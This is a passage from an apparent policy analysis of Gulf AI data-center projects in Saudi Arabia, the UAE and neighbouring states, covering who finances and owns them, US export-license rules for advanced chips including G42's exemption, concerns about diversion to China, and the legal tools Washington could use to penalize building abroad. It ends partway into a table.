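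#### Humain's money

In autumn 2026, Humain's investors and lenders made firmer commitments than most of its customers had. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain, and PIF kept 51%. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI and computing assets.

On 8 November Humain signed two loan agreements, together worth up to $667 million, with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state lender, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and the other $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The loans turn a little over half of a non-binding framework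 from January into binding agreements.

Nexithon reads this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Humain may instead be buying grid equipment because it is a safe purchase now. The equipment needs no US permission, takes years to install and will still be useful if the expected tenants change their minds. Humain's order of chips for 25 MW is small compared with the gigawatts of capacity it talks about.

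Money from outside the Saudi state is less certain. Humain hopes to raise $2.5 billion for a fund that would help pay for 250 MW of data centers it is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. The capacity could eventually rise to 1 GW, according to unnamed people cited in Al Eqtisadiah's *"هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, hopes to list it in Riyadh and New York by 2029, but the company has not set a date or size for the share sale.

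If the fund reaches its first target, Humain would have about $5.8 billion, including Aramco's cash and the Infra loans. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Abu Dhabi, that would pay for roughly 150 MW, including chips. Humain's 2030 target of 1.9 GW would cost around $72 billion. Humain doesn't need to supply all of that itself, because it can borrow against its equity and some tenants will bring their own chips. But it can't get near the target without far more outside money, and lenders will want to see leases first.

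### Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman

All six Gulf monarchies have published national AI strategies, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE have much larger building programs than the other four. Soliman writes that the Boston Consulting Group put those two in the second-highest of its four classes of AI readiness and the rest one class lower.

Qatar is the most ambitious of the four. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, backs Qai, a new company that is to invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. In December 2025, Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture. That is a large sum for a small country, but the partners plan to spread it over several years and several countries, and Qai had barely started when they announced it.

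Bahrain has had Amazon data centers since 2019, so it has more working American cloud capacity than its size would suggest. Satellite images in July 2026 showed damage to two of the data centers after Iran said it had fired missiles at the sites. Microsoft said in March 2025 that it intended to open a cloud region in Kuwait. Oman has a strategy and some local data centers, but nothing close to the projects in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. In these countries, a US penalty would mainly affect ordinary cloud regions.

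### Who owns, pays and rents

The table covers the main projects. "Probably" marks a role inferred from what each partner does, and "unclear" means the companies' announcements do not settle the point. Capacity is for the whole project unless the entry gives a date.

| Project | Site owner | Pays for building | Chip owner | Operator | Tenant or user | Planned | Running today | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
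| Stargate UAE | G42, probably through Khazna | Khazna | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | 1 GW | Probably 0 MW; 200 MW in commissioning | Nagraj, 8 Dec 2026 |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | Probably G42 | G42 | Unclear | G42 with US companies | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | 4 GW | 0 MW | Telecompaper, Dec 2026 |
| Microsoft expansion, UAE | Khazna | Probably Khazna | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers | 200 MW | Unclear | Microsoft, Nov 2025 |
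| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Probably Humain | Joint venture | Probably joint venture | Joint venture | Companies renting compute | 1 GW by 2030 | Some; size unclear | Evertiq, 2 Sep 2026 |
| Humain and Nvidia expansion | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Humain | Unnamed US customer for 50 MW | 84 MW | Unclear | EconoTimes, 22 Oct 2026 |
| Humain and xAI | Probably Humain | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | xAI | 500 MW | Probably 0 MW | Hancock, 9 Sep 2026 |
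| Amazon AI Zone, Riyadh | Unclear | Unclear | Probably Amazon | Amazon | Amazon's cloud customers | 50 MW by 2028 | Probably 0 MW | Al Eqtisadiah, 5 Sep 2026 |
| Microsoft Saudi Arabia East | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Unclear | Due to open Nov 2026 | Al Eqtisadiah, 5 Sep 2026 |
| Oxagon | Neom, which leases land to DataVolt | DataVolt and Humain | Unclear | Unclear | Nebius, up to 50 MW (preliminary) | 1.5 GW | 0 MW | MEED, 1 Sep 2026 |

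In the largest projects, a Gulf company owns the building, and US companies rent space or sell equipment. US companies own more of their ordinary cloud regions, which are much smaller.

Few of the big plans rest on public contracts. Khazna has finished its first two buildings, Aramco and Infra have signed, and AMD's first chips are working. The Nebius agreement is preliminary, and Humain has not published a price for October's Nvidia plan. Some of the other deals may have binding contracts that the companies keep private, as is common for leases. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers, the Gulf's giant projects could end up as expensive real estate with no servers.

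### Gulf money in the United States

The agreements also include Gulf investment in the United States, which Gulf governments can cite when American officials complain about data centers moving abroad. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. That is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds could move a lot of existing money into American assets, but the total is so large that it is better treated as a statement of intent.

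The UAE made a more specific promise in the May 2025 deal. According to the White House, it agreed to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If Abu Dhabi matched all 5 GW, the US data centers would cost about another $190 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate. But the wording is loose enough that a fund could claim to have helped "finance" a gigawatt after buying a small share of it. The amount promised also grows only as fast as the UAE campus, which has two buildings so far.

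Saudi pledges need the same caution. In May 2025 the White House listed a $20 billion pledge from the Saudi company DataVolt for AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States. DataVolt is now building a $1 billion data center in Saudi Arabia and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

Money that investors have raised is a better guide. Al Eqtisadiah reports that MGX, which Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund and G42 launched in 2024, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever dedicated to AI deals. But MGX can also spend it outside the United States, and investors have only promised to supply the cash when MGX finds something to buy. In October 2025 MGX also joined BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and others in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers, a large US operator, for about $40 billion. MGX's share would be much smaller. The purchase transfers existing sites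 to new owners, so it adds to American capacity only if the buyers expand them.

State-backed Gulf funds are among the leading backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX have invested in xAI, and PIF has invested in Luma AI, a California company that makes video models, according to Soliman. Much of this money probably pays for compute in the United States, because these companies do most of their training there, but nobody outside them can say how much.

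Masdar, Abu Dhabi's clean energy company, finished a $950 million solar and battery project in the United States in November, a week before Trump's press conference, according to The National's *Masdar completes $950m solar and battery storage project in US* (2026). Masdar wants up to 25 GW of capacity in the country by 2030. Solar projects like this are relevant to data centers because power is one of the things that American data centers are short of.

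Some Gulf investment abroad is also meant to secure customers for data centers at home. Humain said in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, which is supposed to fill Humain's 500 MW data center. Humain is also planning a venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which could launch by the end of 2026. Amin has said that the fund will invest only in companies that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employing people in the kingdom, Hancock reports.

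## How does the US government control the chips in Gulf data centers?

A Gulf company that owns an AI data center's land, building and power supply may still need the US Commerce Department's permission to install advanced chips there. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of these chips. Its control extends to chips made in Taiwan for Nvidia and AMD because US export law covers some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. G42 has been able to buy these chips without a license since July 2026, but its exemption is due to end on 6 April 2027.

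### How a chip gets to the Gulf

An ordinary licensed shipment goes roughly like this:

1. A Gulf buyer orders servers from the chip designer or from a manufacturer that builds servers around its chips. The seller has to find out who will receive the machines and who will use them, because the purchaser may be neither.
2. The seller applies to BIS for an export license. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application.
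3. If BIS approves, it sets a maximum quantity and attaches conditions, for example on security and reporting.
4. The seller ships the servers, files the details in the government's electronic export system and keeps records for five years.
5. BIS can check on the chips afterwards. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The buyer may also need permission to pass the chips to another company, even one in the same country.

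BIS estimates that an application takes about half an hour to fill in, according to *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of its July decision in the Federal Register. But approval or denial can take months, and may depend as much on relations between the two governments as on the buyer's security.

### The diffusion rule and the first licenses

Gulf buyers already needed licenses for advanced chips when the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule on 13 January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a guide for exporters by the law firm Covington.

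On 13 May, two days before both that deadline and the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule and told officials not to enforce it. This helped the Gulf less than most places, because BIS kept enforcing the older license requirement there. The administration has never formally repealed the diffusion rule, and on 14 July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there was no longer a plan to replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS now uses the rule to require licenses for the most advanced chips going to the UAE, but does not enforce the same requirement for most other countries.

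The U.S. Department of Commerce's published summary of the May 2025 agreement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, provides for a working group and "robust US security standards" but gives no figure for chip imports. Sources told Reuters that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 (*UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

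The actual approvals were slower and smaller, and US operators got theirs first. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE under Biden-era licenses, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. The September approval covered far fewer physical chips, because they were newer models that each do the work of many A100s.

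G42 and Humain had to wait until 19 November 2025 for the US Commerce Department to approve their purchases of Nvidia chips (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At the roughly 3 kilowatts per chip in Humain's October plan, 35,000 chips would use about 105 MW, or about half of the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE. But a GB300 module contains two Nvidia processors, so if the department was counting modules, the approval would cover all 200 MW. That would be consistent with G42 chief executive Peng Xiao's statement in January that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW online.

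Humain may already need more chips than its first approval allows. Its original Nvidia order was for 18,000 chips, and October's expansion adds about 27,000, for a total of about 45,000. Humain will need another license unless Commerce was counting modules rather than chips or has since raised the limit.

### The July 2026 decision

On 10 July 2026 BIS dropped the license requirement for a short list of recipients in the UAE. Its main stated reasons were the country's status as a US "Major Defense Partner" and its help in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. BIS also moved the UAE into a group of countries that get the most favorable export treatment. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their rules (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and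 military equipment*). That is probably why BIS exempts only named recipients there, not the whole country.

| Recipient | Can it get advanced chips without a license? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes, in the UAE | None |
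| MGX | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications for it | None |
| Other UAE companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they can ask to join the list | None |
| Humain and other Saudi companies | No | None |

A shipment qualifies only if the company that finally receives the chips and every end user are on the list. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) warn exporters in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the purchaser's approval alone is not enough. Stargate UAE meets this requirement because G42, OpenAI and Oracle all have approval. If G42 wanted to install chips for a French company to run, the French company would need approval too.

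The list does not name Khazna. BIS approved the US companies' subsidiaries in general, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. This shouldn't matter while Khazna supplies buildings and other companies own the chips, but it could if Khazna wanted to buy chips and rent them out itself.

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which can normally review license applications, has no named role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld there would no longer be room for debate within the administration over companies like G42. This weakens the government's control, because disagreement between departments was one thing that could hold up a doubtful shipment.

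BIS set no maximum on G42's purchases of the most advanced processors, but G42 has to become American within about nine months to keep its exemption without applying again. It does not have to become American to stay in business or go on buying chips. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio overstated this condition when it summed up the decision as letting G42 buy without limit, provided it becomes American within nine months. The body of the article, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), refers more carefully to the lack of a public cap.

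Saudi Arabia received none of the UAE's favourable terms. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE decision to serve as a template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states, but Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), finds nothing in the text showing that BIS plans to repeat it. The UAE's terms may not be final. Combs's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026) reports that Commerce finalized another AI export rule in mid-November. Exporters now have to read the UAE's July terms alongside that rule.

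### What it means for G42 to "become" American

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the decision took effect. (Egan and colleagues give 10 April, but the published text has 6 April.) Morgan Lewis and Squire Patton Boggs both note that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean at least three things, which would place very different burdens on Abu Dhabi.

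The cheapest way to qualify as American would be to incorporate in the US. Export regulations already define a "U.S. person" to include any company organized under US law, so a Delaware holding company might be enough under that definition. The National (2025) found that a company called G42 USA had incorporated in Delaware in January 2025. However, BIS set its condition eighteen months later, so it evidently did not think an American subsidiary made G42 itself American.

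BIS could instead look at where the company is headquartered. It calls the eight approved US companies "U.S.-headquartered", and when it restricts sales to Chinese companies, it looks at the headquarters of the ultimate parent. By that standard, a Delaware company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Abu Dhabi would still count as Emirati.

The most expensive interpretation is that BIS requires majority American ownership. Five days after the decision, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to US investors. By September, the options under discussion included an American majority shareholder or a new company in the United States, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. G42 already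 has Microsoft and Silver Lake as investors, so its executives presumably don't expect minority stakes to satisfy BIS.

The vagueness suits Commerce, which can wait to see what G42 offers before deciding whether it is enough. But it makes financing harder for G42, because nobody can yet tell a bank lending against the next phase of the campus whether the chips will arrive in 2028.

If G42 misses the deadline, its exemption ends automatically. It can ask to stay on the list through the 30-day procedure, and sellers can apply for ordinary licenses in the meantime. BIS did not require G42 to return or switch off chips it already has. The condition that G42 become a US company appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. The binding note ends the exemption on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS", so even after a sale to Americans, G42 would need that notice to keep its exemption.

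The eight US companies have no such deadline. If G42 lost its exemption, OpenAI or Oracle could import and own the chips for Stargate UAE, while Khazna still owned the building. That would keep the project going and give US companies a larger share of a foreign data center. The export rules encourage such ownership, but the tax that Trump threatened in November on companies that build abroad would make it more expensive.

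### Conditions on security, Chinese equipment and customers

The November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce has not published. In January, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Commerce to publish them as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf. The request is reasonable because, without the text, outsiders can't tell whether "rigorous" means guards and cameras or a list of everyone who uses the chips.

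These requirements were conditions of licenses, which G42 no longer needs. They probably still apply to the first 35,000 chips, but the July rule sets no equivalent conditions for later deliveries. Morgan Lewis expects the safeguards that companies built for earlier approvals to keep shaping what US officials want from them. Commerce can now insist on those safeguards mainly through the April deadline, because a company that hopes to stay on the list has a strong reason to act as if the old conditions still applied.

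The July rule has no clause on Chinese equipment. G42 removed Huawei hardware from its operations before Microsoft bought a stake in the company in 2024. Microsoft got a seat on G42's board and, according to TNW, the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. The best-known safeguard against Chinese hardware in Abu Dhabi therefore came out of a private investment, and a change in Microsoft's relationship with G42 could weaken it.

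The rules on customers are stricter, but they only partly cover renting. BIS requires a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, wherever the company operates. The July exemption does not override this requirement. Renting is different because a customer in Shenzhen who logs in to a server in Abu Dhabi never receives the chip. BIS has said that a supplier may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will be used to train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the rule as Covington describes it, training a model for a Chinese shopping app would not by itself trigger the license requirement.

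The limit on tenants at the Abu Dhabi campus closes part of the gap there. But the approved cloud providers rent to their own customers, and checks on those customers have to establish who owns them, because a Chinese company can easily rent through a subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai.

### Matching investment in the United States

The UAE's promise to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own is still in force, at least politically. When BIS eased the controls in July, it announced that the UAE had "reaffirmed its commitment" to matching investments in US AI infrastructure (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)). But the commitment is in the press release, not the regulation. G42's exemption does not depend on how much data center capacity anyone has built in the US, and the published terms contain no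 schedule and no penalty for falling behind.

Peng Xiao made a similar promise in November 2025, saying that G42 would keep matching its Emirati construction with American projects. UAE Preferred's *US, G42 strike AI chip deal in boost for UAE tech sector* reproduces his statement.

One of the few measurable examples is in New York State, where Core42 increased its capacity at the Lake Mariner site from 18 MW to 60 MW in June, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi have 200 MW. But Core42 also has facilities in Dallas, California and Minnesota, and Abu Dhabi could count MGX's share of Aligned Data Centers, so the UAE may well be keeping up by its own count. That would be hard to disprove because the governments have not published a method of counting.

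This is part of the concern in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), which argues that Washington relaxed its controls significantly and that it is unclear what it got in return. The obvious answer is support against Iran, which BIS itself named, but that support had already been given by July. Washington could have collected later on a promise to match each new building.

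### Could the chips end up serving China?

One argument against trusting G42 is its past ties to China. Mattone writes that until two years ago it filled its data centers with Huawei equipment, and that its investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that, according to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which would have required US suppliers to get a license before selling to it. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee also stress Peng Xiao's role in building G42's business with Huawei and the Chinese genomics company BGI.

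Four days before Trump's inauguration, entities linked to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July decision corrupt and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. TNW notes that no one has made a finding of improper conduct. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. The practical danger for G42 is that if she becomes chair in January, she could hold hearings on the exemption just as BIS is deciding whether to extend it.

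The main worry is that a data center could rent its chips to a Chinese customer that hides its identity. This would be simpler than smuggling the chips out, and an inspector would find no servers missing. A rack of Nvidia's newest servers weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling, so it would be hard to remove unnoticed.

The two governments' best answer to this is monitoring. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that lets US officials confirm that nobody is using its UAE clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented" and suggested that other partner countries might adopt it. If it works as he described, Washington would know more about G42's machines than about most American ones. But as of February G42 had only agreed to build the system, and because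 it checks for breaches of export rules, it won't flag a Chinese customer whose use is legal.

Helberg also said that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties with China. He rejected the suggestion that the UAE had bought influence, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, has dismissed the idea that exports to the Gulf open a route to China. G42 credits the July decision to years of compliance work under several US administrations. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, disputed commentary he considered inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security, according to Combs' *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

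Much of this is compatible with the critics' evidence. The intelligence assessment is about 2022, and Helberg was describing the company after it had removed Huawei's equipment. The remaining dispute is whether a company that changed sides for access to chips would stay loyal if it had all the chips it needed. Nobody can settle that from the public record, but G42 could lose its supply of Nvidia chips, and with it most of the value of the Abu Dhabi campus, over one proven case of diversion.

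Washington's position on China has also become harder to follow. On the day of Trump's threat, Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government had approved direct sales to Chinese buyers. Those chips are probably less advanced than the ones going to the Gulf, because US law still bars direct sales of the most advanced chips to China. Even so, it is awkward for the US to approve these sales while warning Abu Dhabi against renting chips to Chinese companies.

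### Control without ownership

If G42 owns a hall full of Nvidia servers in Abu Dhabi and no American company has a share in it, the US government can't switch the servers off or choose the tenants, unless the unpublished license conditions give it those powers. But it can refuse the next shipment or put G42 on the Entity List. If somebody has diverted chips, US companies can't lawfully service them once they know of the violation, and under the export regulations, "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable.

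BIS can use these powers quickly. The UAE's new status is purely administrative, so the Commerce Department can revise it at any time, as Squire Patton Boggs notes. The department also did not have to ask for public comment before issuing the July rule. An exemption from BIS is therefore less secure than a long lease or a treaty.

The US government has the most control over chips that have not yet been delivered. Only 200 MW of the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi is complete, so the other 96% still needs chips, and the servers already there will need replacing within several years. If the US cut off supplies now, G42 could run its existing servers for a while, but it would be left with a small, aging data center on a ten-square-mile site.

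Using that power would also hurt the United States. Nvidia would lose a large customer, OpenAI could lose capacity it is counting on, and the UAE has been an important partner against Iran. The US government might therefore respond to a small breach of the customer rules with a private warning and new checks, and let the chips keep running.

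## By what means could a penalty be imposed, and which Gulf projects would it reach?

Trump probably can't tax a foreign data center without Congress, but he may be able to forbid one. On 20 November he offered nearly the reverse, saying companies could build abroad if they paid. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out that he named no legal authority for the tax, and commentary on the threat has mostly covered only whether Congress would have to act. Lawyers have written much more about Trump's tariffs and chip controls, but that work deals with goods that cross a border, so applying it to a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh takes a good deal of inference.

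### A tax from Congress

Congress has the clearest power to impose a penalty and the widest choice of targets. It could tax what a US company spends on foreign data centers, the income it earns from them or the rent it pays for space in data centers it doesn't own. US law already taxes American parent companies on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earn, so Congress could charge a higher rate on data center income without inventing a new kind of tax. It would have far more trouble taxing a foreign landlord such as Khazna, which earns its rent in Abu Dhabi.

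Congress can't put a 10% tax on servers leaving Texas for Riyadh, because the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court has extended that protection to services closely tied to exporting, such as insurance on an export shipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). But the Court has upheld a general tax on net income, even for a company that did most of its business in exports.

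A tax on owning or renting a data center abroad would, by inference, be closer to the income tax and would probably survive a court challenge. Even a tax on chips might survive if the chips went straight from Taiwan to the Gulf, since they would not be leaving any US state. The political obstacles are much larger, because the new Democratic majority has little reason to send more data centers to American towns.

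### Duties on chips and equipment

An ordinary import duty applies only to goods that enter the United States. It would therefore miss many of the chips in Gulf data centers, such as those in servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi.

Trump's main tariff power for such goods is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. It lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department investigates and finds that they threaten national security. Trump used it on 14 January 2026 to put a 25% duty on a narrow class of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. The duty exempts chips for US data centers, and its real purpose was probably to collect money on sales to China.

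The administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese customers in return for a 25% payment. To collect it, BIS required the chips to pass through a US laboratory for testing before they went on to China, which made them imports subject to a 25% duty.

The same method could work for the Gulf, at least mechanically:

1. Trump extends the duty to the newer chips that Gulf buyers order.
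2. BIS requires Gulf-bound chips to go through a US laboratory. For the UAE, it would first have to end or change the exemption it granted in July.
3. Customs collects the duty when the chips arrive for testing.
4. The seller ships them to the Gulf and tries to recover the money in the price.

The Congressional Research Service finds the Chinese version legally doubtful. Section 232 is for adjusting imports, but the government created these imports to tax them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bans fees "in connection with" an export license application, and a court might see the duty as a disguised export tax. A Gulf version would have the same weaknesses, and the national security argument would be harder to make for a country that BIS has just praised as a defense partner.

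Yet a legally weak levy can last for years if nobody sues. Nvidia could win in court and then lose its licenses, so it has a good reason to pay. Two of its shareholders sued in Delaware over the Chinese arrangement, but they asked for company records, not for the court to cancel the levy. Gulf buyers would face much the same choice as Nvidia.

A broad duty on chips would do more damage in the United States than abroad. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of the US buildout. McKinsey expects total US data center investment of $2.7 trillion from 2025 to 2030, according to CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that opposes wider chip tariffs. The two estimates may not cover the same things, but a duty near that size would give companies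 a reason to leave the United States, unless it exempted US data centers as the January duty does.

Trump could also use other tariff laws. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, lists Sections 122 and 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 122 allows duties of up to 15% for 150 days, and Section 301 lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. He could use Section 301 to threaten tariffs on Emirati aluminum, for example, but that would punish the host country without affecting Microsoft's data center there. Any legal challenge would go to the Court of International Trade and then to the Federal Circuit. Lawfare writes that opponents of the Section 232 duties on metals face "an uphill battle" there.

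### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump used it to impose tariffs until 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize them.

The ruling doesn't strictly cover a charge for building abroad, because such a charge is not a tariff. But if the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, the power to regulate foreign investment probably doesn't include the power to tax it either.

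A ban looks easier to defend. In 2023 President Biden used IEEPA to stop Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies working on AI and chips. Trump could try to forbid US companies from buying land or signing construction contracts for data centers abroad, except for projects he approved. The act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Fines that large would fit his phrase "tremendous penalties" better than any tax he could impose alone.

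Such a ban would still stretch the president's authority under IEEPA. Biden's order was about money going to China, while Trump would have to explain why an American company's own site in an allied country is a foreign threat. He would probably cite his claim that "China will take all of them," and judges seldom second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency. But cloud companies could point to IEEPA's exception for the exchange of information, which a federal judge relied on in part to block Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. And if Trump sold permits to companies that wanted to build anyway, he would again face the problem of raising money without Congress.

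### Export licenses

Export controls are the administration's quickest tool, and they affect Gulf owners as well as American ones. BIS can't charge for a license, but it can attach other conditions. It could, for example, refuse to license chips for a new data hall in Riyadh until the applicant showed that it was building as many megawatts of capacity in the United States.

The July exemption makes this harder in the UAE, where Microsoft, Amazon and six other US companies no longer need licenses. BIS would have to rewrite its list of approved recipients before it could impose such a condition on them. American companies still need licenses in Saudi Arabia, so a Microsoft project there would be easier to delay than a similar one in the UAE.

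A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, the day before Trump's press conference. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This gives American companies in those five countries an advantage over local ones, some of which Trump's tax would take away.

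The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's diffusion rule and closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent compute abroad. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1 MW. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

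G42's July exemption does not override this requirement either. The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so G42 could not avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's workload among buildings on the same network.

At least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response to the rule, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026). BIS had filed the rule only on the Monday of that week, and no tax could have had an effect so soon.

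### Pressure without a written rule

The administration can also discourage building abroad without issuing a formal rule or order. Leber and colleagues write that Commerce reportedly approved the first chips for G42 and Humain only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises. Officials could press American companies in the same way, by offering or withholding federal contracts and support. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and they also want federal help with permits and power.

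A threat of this kind gives a court little to review. If an official tells Oracle that its next federal contract might go more smoothly with fewer sites in Riyadh, Oracle can cancel a site and call it a commercial decision. But pressure works best on companies with something to lose in Washington. Khazna has no Pentagon contract, although G42 needs BIS's goodwill at least until April. Google had not dropped its Finnish plan after two months of Trump's complaints, so even large federal contractors don't always comply.

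### What counts as "building"

Trump's threat to penalize US companies that "build" abroad could cover at least four activities: paying for a data center's construction, owning the servers inside, signing the lease that persuades someone else to construct the site, or supplying the chips. In ordinary usage, only paying for construction counts as building. In the AI industry, however, a site often gets built because a tenant has signed a lease that the landlord can borrow against.

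Tax officials might use companies' accounts to define what is taxed. US accounting rules put most leases of more than a year on the tenant's balance sheet, so a tax on "foreign data center assets" could include a hall that Microsoft rents from Khazna, while a tax on "construction spending" would exclude it. Either version would have to cover subsidiaries, or companies could avoid the tax by building through one in Dubai.

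The tax would also have to define "data center." Deutscher points out that Amazon's foreign sites contain many AI chips but also run ordinary software, and that some are older than large language models. If the tax applied only to buildings with more than a certain share of AI chips, Amazon could spread those chips over more buildings. If it applied to every data center, it would cover banks' backup systems in Bahrain as well as OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi.

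The table shows how the instruments could apply to four kinds of Gulf project. Its entries are inferences from the laws, because the government has not used any of these instruments against such a project.

| Kind of project | Example | Tax on US builders | Emergency ban | Export license conditions | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
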